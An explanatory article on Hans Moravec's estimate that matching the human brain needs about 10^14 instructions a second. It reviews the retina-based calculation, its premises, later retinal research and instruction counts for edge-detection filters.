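# Moravec's estimate of the human brain's computing power from the retina

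## The estimate in outline

Moravec's estimate is a calculation of how fast a computer would have to run to match the human brain. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, the thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. He estimated that a computer program would need about a billion (10^9) steps a second to do what the retina does. By his measure the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so it would need about 10^14 steps a second, or a hundred trillion. Moravec gave the argument its standard form in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), where he also forecast that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he had used the same figure for the retina but a smaller scaling factor, which gave 10^13 steps a second for the brain.

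Moravec measures computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is an elementary command to the processor, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory or jumping to another place in the program. 1,000 MIPS is therefore 10^9 instructions per second, and 100 million MIPS is 10^14. Most later writers use FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of numbers stored as digits with an exponent, as in scientific notation. The word "operation" covers both units, but they do not convert exactly, since many instructions do no arithmetic and some processors do many arithmetic operations in a single instruction. Moravec used the units loosely. His 1991 essay *The Universal Robot* gives the retina's figure in "computations" (a billion per second, the power of a Cray 2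 supercomputer) and the brain's in arithmetic operations. Some imprecision in the units is acceptable because the estimate aims only at the nearest power of ten.

### Machines too slow to see

Moravec came to the question while working on stereo vision at Stanford University in the early 1970s. In stereo vision, a program works out how far away things are by comparing images from different viewpoints. The laboratory's mainframe was a PDP-10, the standard computer for artificial intelligence research at the time, and it ran at about 1 MIPS. Moravec recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that it soon became obvious this was hopelessly slow for even simple stereo vision in real time, and that matching the rest of the nervous system would take far more computing power.

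In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec described writing a program to drive a vehicle through a cluttered space with a television camera as its only sense. The program did only what was necessary: it tracked objects from one image to the next and estimated their distance from how they shifted as the vehicle moved. Even so, each frame took several minutes. To test whether a change helped, he often had to process tens of frames, which took hours, so he could not consider any idea that slowed the computation by another factor of 10 or 100.

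In *Power and Presence* (1998), a chapter of his later book, Moravec describes a "long stall" from 1960 to 1990, when the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. Computing became much cheaper over those years, but the amount spent on each machine fell just as quickly, from $10 million for supercomputers in the mid-1960s to $10,000 for workstations in the late 1980s.

Moravec's doctoral adviser, John McCarthy, was one of the founders of artificial intelligence. McCarthy held that existing computers were fast enough for human-level intelligence but that researchers lacked the theoretical breakthroughs; he joked that the job needed two Newtons and three Einsteins. In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), Moravec made two estimates of how far computers fell short of the necessary power.

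Moravec based one calculation on vision. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, the eye handles about ten images a second, and he judged the visual cortex thick enough for about a thousand successive layers of simple processing. That makes 10,000 passes over a million-point image every second. A PDP-10 running efficient code needed about 160 seconds for one pass, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match the human visual system. He then reduced this figure by a factor of about ten, because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture.

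Moravec's other calculation counted how often neurons can switch, setting aside what they do. Forty billion neurons, each either firing or silent and able to change once a millisecond, can make 40 trillion changes a second. He rated the PDP-10 at no more than ten million on the same scale, and again rounded the gap to a factor of a million. He later wrote that his 1970s comparison of switching in brains and circuits had given about 10^12 operations per second, equivalent to a million 1-MIPS machines. He said other researchers thought this number horribly pessimistic.

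McCarthy answered the essay in the same month, in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas then current in AI would produce human-level intelligence even on machines a billion times faster, and he thought the computers of the time could reach it if programmed well enough. He also used Moravec's numbers to argue that if brute force could solve vision, someone ought to be able to demonstrate it, slowly, on a single image. If full visual processing takes a thousand passes at 160 seconds each, a PDP-10 can process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time.

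This is a good objection, and it applies to every later version of the estimate. Someone can know how fast a machine must be to run the right program without knowing how to write that program. Moravec's account of his vehicle offers part of a reply, since a researcher who waits hours for each result tries fewer ideas and finds the right program later, if at all. McCarthy partly agreed, allowing that the million-times-faster machines Moravec wanted might well be part of the quickest route to artificial intelligence.

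### Two ways to price a brain

The switching calculation and the retina calculation are different kinds of estimate, and the usual names for the two kinds come from Carlsmith (2020), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a review for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In the mechanistic method, one counts the brain's working parts and estimates the computation needed to simulate each. Carlsmith's version starts from the spikes, or electrical pulses, that arrive at synapses, the junctions between neurons. He allows 10^13 to 10^15 of these arrivals a second across the brain and 1 to 100 floating-point operations to model the effect of each, which gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Moravec's count of switching neurons is a crude version of the same method. It assumes that every neuron changes state a thousand times a second, whereas Carlsmith estimates that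 a synapse receives a spike about once a second or less, and it leaves out the synapses.

In the functional method, one picks a region of the brain whose job a computer can already do, finds out how much computing power the job takes, and scales that up to the whole brain. This avoids having to decide which details of the biology matter. A neuron may do something chemically elaborate, but if a short program produces the same useful output, the estimate counts only the computing power the program needs. However, the method requires knowing what the region does, and neuroscientists mostly do not know this outside the parts that deal directly with the senses and the muscles.

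Moravec was explicit that his later figure of 10^14 instructions a second estimates the computing power needed to reproduce the brain's functions. Divided among 100 billion neurons, it gives each neuron 1,000 instructions a second. Moravec conceded that this is probably too little to simulate a real neuron, which can send 1,000 finely timed pulses a second. He had in mind very efficient programs that reproduce what an assembly of a thousand or so neurons achieves together, without simulating each cell.

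Neither method gives the minimum number of operations needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only example is an old bridge. By counting its bricks, the builder learns that this many are enough, but not whether half as many would be. Similarly, a working vision program's instruction count shows how many operations are enough for what the program does, but a cleverer programmer might need fewer.

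### The retina

The retina is brain tissue that lies outside the skull's main cavity. It grows out of the embryonic brain and stays connected to it by the optic nerve. It is transparent and at most about half a millimetre thick. In *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998), Moravec writes that it contains about 100 million neurons of five kinds.

Signals start in the light receptors, the rods and cones. Rods work in dim light, while cones work in bright light and provide colour and fine detail. The receptors pass their signals to bipolar cells and horizontal cells. Bipolar cells are narrow, and each carries signals onward from a small group of receptors. Horizontal cells spread sideways and link receptors across a wider area, so light on one spot can reduce the response to light on neighbouring spots, which sharpens contrast. Amacrine cells make another set of sideways connections, among the bipolar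 cells and the ganglion cells, which form the last layer and are the retina's only output. Each ganglion cell sends one long fibre, its axon, across the inner surface of the eye, and about a million of these fibres leave together as the optic nerve.

The retina has more than 100 million receptors but only about a million optic nerve fibres, so the nerve cannot carry a point-by-point copy of the light on the retina. In Moravec's account, each fibre instead signals differences in brightness within one small patch of the image, either across space (an edge) or over time (movement).

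Moravec chose the retina for several reasons. Anatomists and physiologists understood its structure and function better than those of almost any other assembly of neurons, and in *The Universal Robot* he called it the best understood major circuit in the human nervous system. It lies at the edge of the nervous system, where experimenters can reach it even in a living animal, and its job is simple compared with the brain's other work. Robot builders like Moravec had also already written programs that find edges and movement in video, so he could estimate how many computer instructions the retina's work would take. Few other regions of the nervous system were both well understood and matched by existing programs.

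### The arithmetic and its five premises

The calculation itself takes two lines:

10^6 patches × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10^9 instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS, for one retina.

10^9 × 100,000 = 10^14 instructions a second, or 100 million MIPS, for the brain.

Written out as an argument, it rests on five premises.

1. The retina's work consists of detecting edges and motion. Whatever else goes on in the tissue adds little that a computer would have to pay for.
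2. The retina makes these detections at about a million points, one for each fibre of the optic nerve, and renews them about ten times a second.
3. A computer needs about 100 instructions to make one such detection from comparable video images.
4. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina.
5. Retinal tissue is representative of brain tissue, so that a piece of brain does about as much computing as a piece of retina of the same size.

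Moravec was more confident in some of these premises than in others. The figures of a million points and ten images a second come from his 1976 calculation, as does, in effect, the number of instructions per detection. A PDP-10 executes about a million instructions a second, so taking 160 seconds to process a million-point image works out to about 160 instructions a point. In his 2000 essay *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that each assessment of whether a boundary is present takes "over 100 calculations".

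Moravec was more cautious about the step from the retina to the whole brain. In the same essay he justified this step by saying that the rest of the brain's neurons seem to work about as hard as those of the visual system, though he admitted that most of the brain remained mysterious. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he called the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

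The number of points, the repetition rate, the instructions per detection and the ratio of sizes are multiplied together, so an error in any of them changes the estimate in proportion. If all four were too low by a factor of three, the brain's figure would be too low by a factor of 81, while errors in opposite directions would partly cancel. The estimate also assumes that the retina detects only edges and motion, and that its tissue is typical of the brain's. Neither assumption appears in the product as a number, so an error in either can't be corrected in the same way. If the ganglion cells report more than edges and motion, the hundred instructions cover only part of the retina's work, and the 10^9 is too low by whatever computation the rest requires. If a cubic millimetre of cortex computes much more or much less than a cubic millimetre of retina, scaling up from the retina to the brain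 gives the wrong answer even if every number in the retina calculation is right.

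## What the retina was said to compute

Moravec assumes that the retina's work consists of detecting edges and motion, and that it does this at a million points, ten times a second. Both assumptions are about what the ganglion cells send down the optic nerve.

A ganglion cell responds to light in one small patch of the image, its receptive field. In the textbook account, the patch has a central spot and a surrounding ring, and light on one has the opposite effect to light on the other. The cell's signal therefore depends on the difference in brightness between the two.

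### Edges and motion in numbers

A program can do the same subtraction on a grid of brightness values. In an example image, the three left-hand columns have a brightness of 20 and the three right-hand columns have a brightness of 80. Every row is alike, and the image continues unchanged on all sides. The program subtracts the average brightness of each point's eight neighbours from the point's own brightness.

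| Column | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Centre minus surround | 0 | 0 | −22.5 | +22.5 | 0 | 0 |

At column 4, three of the neighbours have a brightness of 20 and five have 80. Their average is 57.5, and subtracting it from the point's own brightness of 80 leaves 22.5. At column 3 the proportions are reversed and the result is −22.5. Everywhere else a point matches its neighbours and the result is zero, leaving only the edge. Adding the same amount of light to the whole image does not change these results. A ganglion cell cannot fire a negative number of pulses, so the retina has two kinds. ON-centre cells fire more when the centre is brighter than the surround, and OFF-centre cells fire more when it is darker.

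Motion detection compares brightness over time. Suppose the edge has moved one column to the left in the next image, so that column 3 goes from 20 to 80. Subtracting the old image from the new one gives 60 at column 3 and zero elsewhere. A lamp switched on at column 3 would give the same result, so to find the direction of movement the program also needs the change from one image earlier. If column 4 brightened then and column 3 brightens now, the edge is moving left.

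Some ganglion cells do signal direction. *Eye Smarter than Scientists Believed* (Gollisch and Meister, 2010), a review of research on retinal circuits, describes cells that fire strongly when a spot or bar moves one way and not at all when it moves in certain other directions. Movement across a tenth of the receptive field is enough to produce this effect, which physiologists reported in rabbits in 1964. Moravec, however, wrote of differences in light intensity "over space or time", which require only subtraction, a simpler computation than detecting direction.

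### A million fibres, ten times a second

Moravec counted one detection per fibre because each fibre carries a single signal, no matter how many receptors and intermediate cells contribute to it. He matched the million fibres with a video image of a million pixels, about the size of a high-definition television picture.

Carlsmith explains the rate of ten a second as roughly the frequency at which people can no longer tell individual images apart. Steven LaValle gives a similar threshold in *Frame rates*, a section of his textbook on virtual reality. He writes that viewers see apparent motion from as few as two frames a second and begin to lose the ability to distinguish single frames at about ten.

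In *Mind Children* (1988), however, Moravec conceded that people can see a light flicker at much higher rates, up to about 50 flashes a second. If someone can see a flicker, the ganglion cells' signals must contain it, and ten images a second are too few to carry it. Repeating the whole calculation 50 times a second gives

10^6 × 100 × 50 = 5 × 10^9 instructions a second for the retina,

and 5 × 10^14 for the brain, five times Moravec's figures. A strict accounting would go further. To register a flash, a program has to sample both its bright and its dark phase, which means at least 100 samples a second and a retina figure of 10^10.

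These higher totals assume that the program redoes all its work at every step, which is unnecessary. Detecting flicker at a point takes one subtraction and one comparison, far fewer than 100 instructions, and the program does not have to find the edges in a steady scene again 50 times a second. Flicker alone is therefore a weak reason to multiply the estimate by five.

The timing of the ganglion cells' signals is better evidence for a faster rate. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister* (2019), the notes of an interview with Carlsmith, reports Meister's view that the retina's immediate response has a timescale of ten milliseconds. Gollisch and Meister also describe a type of ganglion cell in the salamander that fires a short burst whenever a new image appears, almost regardless of what the image contains. The burst comes earlier if the cell's patch has turned dark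 and later if it has turned bright, so the relative timing of the first pulses already represents the image. A program that refreshed its output every 100 milliseconds would lose that information. When their review appeared, nobody had shown that primate ganglion cells use the same code, but ten updates a second looks low even if they don't.

### The microtubule objection

Moravec defended his first premise in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), an exchange with readers of his 1998 article published in the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*. One reader, Paul Hughes, objected that Moravec had ignored microtubules, the protein tubes that form part of a cell's internal skeleton. Hughes asked why Moravec and others still treated the neuron as a simple on/off switch when it had so much internal structure. If networks of microtubules turned out to be vital to the brain's computing,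 he wrote, Moravec would have to multiply his figures by at least 100.

Moravec replied, in line with the functional method, that his comparison started with the whole retina and not with neurons. If microtubules do something useful in a retinal cell, the effect must already appear in the signals that leave the eye. Another commentator, Włodzisław Duch, saw no evidence that microtubules take part in the brain's computations, and noted that they occur in the cells of all plants and animals. Moravec's answer holds whether or not microtubules take part in computation, because it assumes nothing about how the tissue works.

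Moravec's approach assumes that every result the retina produces is already known. He acknowledged this, writing that the approach covers all the relevant mechanisms "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects".

### What researchers have found since

The retina's anatomy already gave reason to suspect that the list was incomplete. Gollisch and Meister point out that the horseshoe crab adapts to light and sharpens its image within a single layer of photoreceptors, whereas the vertebrate retina contains at least 50 types of cell. If the vertebrate retina did only those two jobs, its additional cell types would have little to do. Gollisch and Meister argue that many ganglion cells instead pick out specific features of the scene. Assessing Moravec's estimate therefore also requires knowing how much work detecting each feature would add for a computer.

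Motion anticipation is one of the more surprising computations attributed to the retina. A cone takes several tens of milliseconds to reach its peak response, during which a well-served tennis ball travels about two metres. Despite this delay, experiments published in 1999 found that the ganglion cells' activity kept level with a moving object or ran along its leading edge. Because receptive fields are wide, cells ahead of the object start to fire before it reaches them. A gain control, which lowers a cell's sensitivity once it has begun responding, then silences the cells farther back. If the object turns sharply, the wave of activity continues straight on for a few tens of milliseconds before it catches up.

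A program could imitate this by keeping a running average of each cell's recent output and scaling the next output down accordingly, which would add perhaps ten instructions per cell to the subtraction it already does. But the correction is shorter than the 100 milliseconds between Moravec's images, so a program that reproduced it continuously would have to run several times faster than he assumed, and that faster rate accounts for almost all the added computation here.

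The response to an omitted stimulus also seems to require little computation. When experimenters show the retina a regular series of flashes and then leave one out, some ganglion cells fire when the missing flash was due. In 2010 there were two competing explanations. One was that an oscillator in the retina synchronizes with the flashes and continues after they stop. The other was that much of the effect comes from combining signals from cells that respond to brightening with signals from cells that respond to dimming. Simulating an oscillator takes two stored numbers and a few multiplications per step, and combining the signals takes even less.

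Light adaptation has a much larger effect on what the retina can do. Over a day the surrounding light varies by a factor of about a billion, while a neuron's firing rate can vary by a factor of only about 100. The retina lowers its sensitivity in proportion to the average light level, so the ganglion cells' signals depend mainly on how much light objects reflect and little on how brightly they are lit. Moravec mentioned this ability in his reply to Hughes, though his estimate doesn't count it separately. Meister said in the Open Philanthropy interview that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and that most of the computation in a model of the whole retina would be for other things. If updating the three variables took 20 instructions, doing so at a million points ten times a second would add 2 × 10^8 instructions a second, a fifth of Moravec's total.

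Adaptation to patterns could take more computation. After some time in surroundings full of horizontal bars, ganglion cells become less sensitive to horizontal patterns and more sensitive to vertical ones. Gollisch and Meister propose that the connections from bipolar cells to each ganglion cell weaken with use and recover with rest. A ganglion cell typically has 10 to 100 of these connections, so a program that copied the mechanism would have to store and adjust up to 100 connection strengths per cell, which is as much work as Moravec allowed for the entire detection. But the connections take five to ten seconds to recover, so the program could adjust them once a second or less often, and the extra work would fall to about a tenth of Moravec's allowance.

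Suppression during eye movements is simpler. When the eye jumps, in a movement called a saccade, the image sweeps across the retina for tens of milliseconds and is useless for vision. Many types of ganglion cell fall nearly silent during the sweep. The review attributes this to amacrine cells that respond to movement of the whole image and inhibit the ganglion cells. Idrees, Baumann and colleagues (2022), in *Suppression without inhibition*, argue for a retinal contribution that does not rely on inhibition. A program that reproduces the review's mechanism needs one measure of overall movement and one subtraction per point, but it might need neither if the suppression does not rely on inhibition.

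A related group, the object-motion-sensitive cells, distinguishes the movement of an object from the movement of the eye. Even when a person stares at a fixed point, the eye drifts and trembles, so a plain motion detector would respond constantly across the whole image. The object-motion-sensitive cells stay silent when the whole image moves together and fire when the patch in front of them moves differently from its background. They compare movement in the centre with movement summed over a broad surrounding region. Because neighbouring regions overlap almost completely, a program can update a running total as it moves from one point to the next instead of summing each region separately, which again takes only a few instructions.

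Of the tasks in the review, seeing in near darkness may be the one that needs the most computation. A ganglion cell collects signals from many hundreds of rods, of which only one or a few may have caught a photon, while all of them produce electrical noise. In the mouse, each rod's signal has to pass a threshold before the next cell adds it to the others. This removes half to three-quarters of the real photon signals but even more of the noise. Adding the signals first would bury the real ones in noise, so a faithful program would have to filter and test each of around 100 million rods separately. At five instructions per rod, ten times a second, that comes to 5 × 10^9 instructions per second, five times Moravec's figure for the whole retina. The functional method could leave this work out, since the noise is a defect of rods and a machine with quieter sensors would not have to remove it.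 Moravec's own comparison was with a million-pixel video image, in which each pixel has already gathered its light.

Gollisch and Meister drew on studies of salamanders, mice, rabbits and other animals, and the results do not always apply to people. They reject the idea that primates leave such processing to the brain, citing several effects that physiologists have confirmed in primate retinas. They make an exception for the very centre of the fovea, the small region people use for fine detail. Each ganglion cell there receives signals from few cones, often only one, so circuits that combine many inputs cannot work in the same way.

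### About twenty kinds of ganglion cell

Humans have about 20 types of ganglion cell, and the cells of each type together cover the visual field. *The Retina Dissects the Visual Scene into Distinct Features* (Roska and Meister, 2014) describes the result as 20 neural representations of the "movie" that enters the eye. Several fibres of different types signal different things about the same place, so a million fibres do not correspond to a million separate picture points.

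This changes what Moravec's million represents more than it changes his calculation. A program must still produce a million outputs. Some take less computation, because an ON-centre and an OFF-centre cell covering the same spot need the same subtraction with opposite signs, which the program can do once for both. Others may need far more computation than an edge detection.

Recent work on the human fovea suggests that the simple kind dominates there. *Connectome of a human foveal retina* (Kim, Packer and colleagues, 2025) maps the cells and connections in a block of tissue less than a fifth of a millimetre across, from the eye of a 52-year-old donor. Of its 599 ganglion cells, 536 were midget cells, which have very small receptive fields and carry fine detail. Together with two other well-known kinds, parasol and small bistratified cells, they made up 96% of the total. In macaque monkeys,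 the small bistratified cells compare blue light with yellow, which a program can do with the same kind of subtraction, applied to colours.

In the version published in 2026, *Approaching a connectome of the human foveal retina*, the same team sorted the foveal ganglion cells into 13 types, compared with about 20 in the outer human retina and more than 40 in the mouse. They take this as support for the idea that the human fovea lost a range of specialised feature detectors in exchange for precision. This fits Moravec's first premise fairly well, although even midget cells depart from the textbook account. *Mapping nonlinear receptive field structure in primate retina at single cone resolution* (2015) found that OFF midget cells combine their inputs nonlinearly, through small subunits, so subtracting the surround from the centre only approximates what they do.

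The peripheral retina is more varied than the fovea. Midget cells make up about 90% of ganglion cells in the fovea and 40 to 45% in the periphery, according to *Synchronization of visual perception within the human fovea* (2025). In *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025) recorded from 936 ganglion cells of 12 types in the macaque peripheral retina while presenting 10,000 photographs for a tenth of a second each. Cells of the same type responded alike, and most types differed clearly from one another. In one pair of types, the slowest responses of one type peaked before the fastest responses of the other.

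These experiments establish that the types send different signals, but nobody yet knows what many of the types are signalling. Kling and colleagues note that roughly 16 of the rarer types supply about a third of the fibres in the optic nerve, and that few studies have tested them with natural images. Their own images were grey and still, so they would have missed any response to colour or moving objects. E.J. Chichilnisky, a co-author of the study, had earlier described the general difficulty to Carlsmith in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor E.J. Chichilnisky* (2020). His laboratory had recorded from about 500,000 ganglion cells, but he thought even this might not be enough, because showing a retina every possible stimulus would take lifetimes.

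By Moravec's own condition, his defence against Hughes is no longer complete. Physiologists reported motion anticipation in 1999, sensitivity to object motion in its modern form in 2003 and the detailed retinal response to omitted flashes in 2007, all after he wrote. None of this is evidence for computation in microtubules, since Gollisch and Meister explain these effects with circuits of ordinary filters, thresholds and sums. Apart from night vision, the known additions would raise the work per update by well under a factor of two, less than the factor of five that comes from updating 50 times a second.

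Moravec's estimate could be further off for the rarer cell types. Many have wide receptive fields, and a cell that combines a hundred small subunits could easily need ten times the instructions of one edge detection. If a third of the fibres needed ten times as many instructions as Moravec allowed and the rest needed what he said, the retina's total would be four times his figure. For the rare types to raise the total tenfold on their own, each of their fibres would have to need 28 times as many instructions as an edge detection. Chichilnisky expected some variation in complexity between types of neuron but saw no reason to think that some would be radically simple and others radically complicated.

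## The hundred instructions per detection

Most of the retina's outputs are simple comparisons of brightness, whatever the rarer ganglion cells do. Moravec allowed 100 computer instructions for each comparison. This is the only number in his calculation that comes from computer programs. The million points come from anatomy, the ten images a second from human perception, and the scaling factor from the size of the brain.

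### Where the figure came from

In his 1998 article, Moravec states the figure in a single sentence, without naming a program or citing a timed test. *Mind Children*, published ten years earlier, gives slightly more detail. According to Carlsmith, Moravec divided the retina's work there into two kinds of operation, centre-surround comparison and motion detection, and wrote that in his experience with robot vision such operations took around 100 calculations. The whole estimate therefore depends on one programmer's judgement of how much computation his programs needed.

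In 2004 Moravec recalled working out the figure in the mid-1980s, when he redid his earlier power calculations for *Mind Children*. He compared the known function of the retina with "roughly equivalent computer vision steps". His old adviser McCarthy read the manuscript and wrote in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986) that it "needs full references, so that readers can follow his tracks". McCarthy was commenting on the whole book, but the hundred calculations are a good example of what he meant.

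Moravec did not always assume a hundred instructions per detection. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he put a well-coded detection at "a few hundred" instructions and the retina at "over 1,000 MIPS", yet he still gave the brain almost 100 million MIPS. If "a few hundred" means 300, the retina needs 3,000 MIPS, and the same scaling factor gives 3 × 10^14 instructions a second for the brain. His own numbers therefore leave the brain estimate uncertain by a factor of about three.

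### His own vision programs

Moravec had been writing vision programs for over a decade when he made this judgement. *Towards Automatic Visual Obstacle Avoidance* (Moravec, 1977) lists a picture comparator and a high-pass filter among his routines. The filter keeps abrupt changes in brightness and removes gradual ones, which is nearly what a centre-surround comparison does.

Moravec's doctoral thesis, *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World* (1980), gives running times for two other routines. One is the correlator, which takes a small patch from one image and finds the matching patch in another. It slides a window over the second image and compares the two patches pixel by pixel at each position. Each pixel comparison takes three PDP-10 instructions and about a microsecond. A 6 × 6 pixel window needs 36 × 3 = 108 instructions at each position, and an 8 × 8 window needs 192.

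These numbers are close to both "about 100" and "a few hundred". But Moravec never connected the correlator with the retina, and matching a patch is a different task from detecting an edge. The similarity shows only that operations of about this size were common in his work.

The thesis also indicates how much time a working program spends outside its innermost steps. To find an 8 × 8 window in a 16 × 16 area, the correlator tries 81 positions and makes 5,184 pixel comparisons. At a microsecond each, these would take 5.2 milliseconds, but Moravec puts the whole search at about 10 milliseconds. Scoring each match and keeping track of the best one presumably account for much of the difference. An instruction count that covers only the arithmetic on pixels could easily be too low by a factor of two.

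The other routine, which Moravec called the interest operator, chooses features to track. It takes the differences in brightness between adjacent pixels in four directions, squares them, adds them up over a small window and keeps the smallest of the four sums. Brightness does not vary along a straight edge, so for most edges one of the sums is close to zero and the program passes over them in favour of corners. Although its purpose is the reverse of edge detection, it uses the same basic operations.

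On a KL-10, a later model of the PDP-10, the interest operator took about 75 milliseconds for an image of 260 × 240 pixels. It worked on a copy reduced to half the width and height, so it spent just under five microseconds on each of about 15,600 pixels. At the correlator's rate of three instructions per microsecond, that is roughly 15 instructions per pixel. Moravec had written the main computation in assembly language, which gives the programmer direct control over each instruction. Even in 1980, code written that carefully could do some low-level vision in far fewer than 100 instructions per point.

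### From white lines to cluttered bins

Moravec's 1998 article also contains broader evidence about the cost of machine vision, a ladder of tasks that programs had managed at different speeds.

| MIPS | Task | Moravec's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extracting simple features in real time | Tracking a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 | Following complex grey-scale patches | Smart bombs, cruise missiles, early self-driving vans |
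| 100 | Following moderately unpredictable features | Roads, on long trips by the Navlab vehicles |
| 1,000 | Coarse three-dimensional awareness of the surroundings | Medium-resolution stereo vision, including his own programs |
| 10,000 | Finding three-dimensional objects in clutter | Programs that pick parts out of a jumbled bin |

The last row is an extrapolation. The bin-picking and similar high-resolution programs took about an hour on a 10-MIPS machine, or about 36 billion instructions. A 10,000-MIPS machine would finish in about 3.6 seconds. Moravec had no data beyond this point because larger experiments would have taken longer than a research career and exceeded the computers' memory.

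The retina estimate of 1,000 MIPS falls on the fourth row. It cannot be checked directly against the ladder because the rows describe whole tasks. A program that follows a white line can ignore most of the picture, while the retina processes all of it. A stereo program, however, has to calculate distances, which the retina does not do.

Moravec's own stereo program allows a rough comparison. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* he described software that used thousands of stereo camera measurements to map a room in three dimensions, accurate to about a centimetre. At 1,000 MIPS it processed more than one view a second, so each view took less than a billion instructions. The retina estimate allows 100 million instructions for each million-pixel image, and detecting edges is much simpler than mapping a room. The two figures are compatible, but the comparison is too rough to show whether the hundred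 instructions per detection is wrong by a factor of three or even ten.

### Counting the instructions in a filter

A direct count gives a better check. The one below is an illustration, not Moravec's own.

Suppose a program detects edges with a 5-by-5-pixel centre-surround filter. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel by a weight, positive in the centre and negative in the surround, and adds up the products. If the total passes a threshold, the program reports an edge. On a simple processor this takes 25 instructions to load the pixels from memory, 25 multiplications, 24 additions, one comparison and one instruction to store the result, 76 in all.

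This count excludes the instructions for finding each pixel's address. If the program goes through the pixels in a loop, it must also advance to the next address, test whether it has finished and jump back to the start of the loop. Those three instructions for each of 25 pixels bring the total to 151. The programmer can avoid them by writing out the steps for each pixel separately, as Moravec did in his correlator. The 5 × 5 filter therefore takes somewhat less or somewhat more than 100 instructions, depending on how the programmer handles addresses.

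The width of the filter makes a larger difference. A filter *n* pixels wide takes *n*² loads, *n*² multiplications, *n*² − 1 additions, a comparison and a store, for a total of 3*n*² + 1 instructions. That is 28 instructions for a 3 × 3 filter and 676 for a 15 × 15 filter.

Programmers can reduce the computation that wide filters need. A blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, is separable if its weights are the product of a horizontal and a vertical pattern. The program can then blur along the rows, then along the columns of the result. For a width of 15, this takes 30 multiplications per pixel instead of 225. A centre-surround filter is not usually separable, but the program can make one by subtracting a wide separable blur from a narrow one.

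Each of a blur's two passes takes *n* loads, *n* multiplications and *n* − 1 additions, and storing the result of the first pass takes one more instruction, so a blur takes 6*n* − 1 instructions. Even if both blurs use the full width, together they take 12*n* − 2. The subtraction, the comparison and the final store bring the total to 12*n* + 1.

The program needs even fewer instructions if the surround is a plain average over a square. As the square moves, the program adds the pixels that enter it to a running total and subtracts those that leave. It keeps one running total along the rows and another down the columns, and updating them takes 11 instructions per point. Five more instructions load the centre pixel, scale it, subtract the total, compare and store. The number of instructions is the same for a square of any width.

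| Filter | Direct method | Difference of two separable blurs | Running totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 28 | 37 | 16 |
| 5 × 5 | 76 | 61 | 16 |
| 15 × 15 | 676 | 181 | 16 |

Moravec's figure is in the middle of this range. Small filters suit the centre of the fovea, where a ganglion cell often receives signals from a single cone, while cells elsewhere in the retina collect light over wider areas. A program can still handle a wide receptive field in fewer than 676 instructions. Moravec was estimating how much computation efficient programs need, and an efficient programmer would not use the direct method at that width. The running total needs few instructions partly because it crudely gives every pixel in the surround the same weight.

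Detecting motion adds few instructions. The program needs six to find a change in brightness. It loads the new value, loads the old one, subtracts, drops the sign, compares the result with a threshold and stores the answer.

Detecting the direction of motion takes a few more instructions. The program first subtracts the old brightness from the new at every point and stores the change, using four instructions. It then multiplies the latest change at a point by the previous change at its right-hand neighbour. This product is large and positive when an edge has moved left from the neighbour to the point. The program also computes the opposite product, for movement to the right, and subtracts it from the first. The sign of the result gives the direction. Including loads, comparison and store, this horizontal check takes eight instructions. The vertical check takes seven because two of the values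 are already available, which brings the total to 19.

The 5 × 5 edge filter and the direction detector together take 95 instructions. The close match with Moravec's 100 depends on using a filter five pixels wide, which nothing in the retina requires, and on leaving out the camera noise suppression that a practical program would need. The count does show that 100 instructions is a realistic allowance for a small, competently written detector, and that a factor of about five either way covers most reasonable choices of filter and method.

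One hundred instructions would be far too few to simulate the cells themselves. The retina has about 100 neurons for every fibre in the optic nerve, so Moravec's estimate allows one instruction per neuron at each update. He wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that representing each neuron explicitly would increase the computation needed, "maybe a lot". The filter avoids this extra computation because it calculates in one sum the result that the receptors, horizontal cells and bipolar cells produce together.

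### Sandberg's objection to MIPS

In the peer commentary on Moravec's 1998 article, Anders Sandberg, a researcher in computational neuroscience, questioned the use of MIPS as a unit. He wrote that a machine's MIPS rating depends heavily on the processor's architecture and on the benchmark, the test program used to measure speed. He thought MIPS probably worked well for comparing similar programs on similar machines, but doubted that it was informative about very different systems, which would include a brain and a computer.

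Sandberg's example was the contrast between RISC and CISC processors. A RISC (reduced instruction set) processor has simple instructions, so it needs more of them for a given job. A CISC (complex instruction set) processor can combine several steps in one instruction, such as fetching a number from memory and multiplying by it. With that instruction, the direct 5 × 5 filter no longer needs 25 separate loads, so it takes 51 instructions instead of 76. The work is the same, but anyone who counts instructions would conclude that edge detection took a third less computation.

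Moravec replied that he used MIPS only as a convenient common notation. He rated recent machines by their scores on standard suites of test programs, counting one unit of SPEC-92 as 1 MIPS, one unit of SPEC-95 as 40 and one unit of MacBench as 0.66. These suites test memory access as well as calculation, and he said the ratings usually agreed to within a factor of two.

This reply shows that Moravec could compare the speeds of ordinary computers fairly, which matters for forecasting when a machine will reach a given rating. But the hundred instructions are a count of steps in a program, and a benchmark rating does not measure how many steps an edge detection takes. A strict comparison would require running the same edge detector on a machine with a known rating and timing it.

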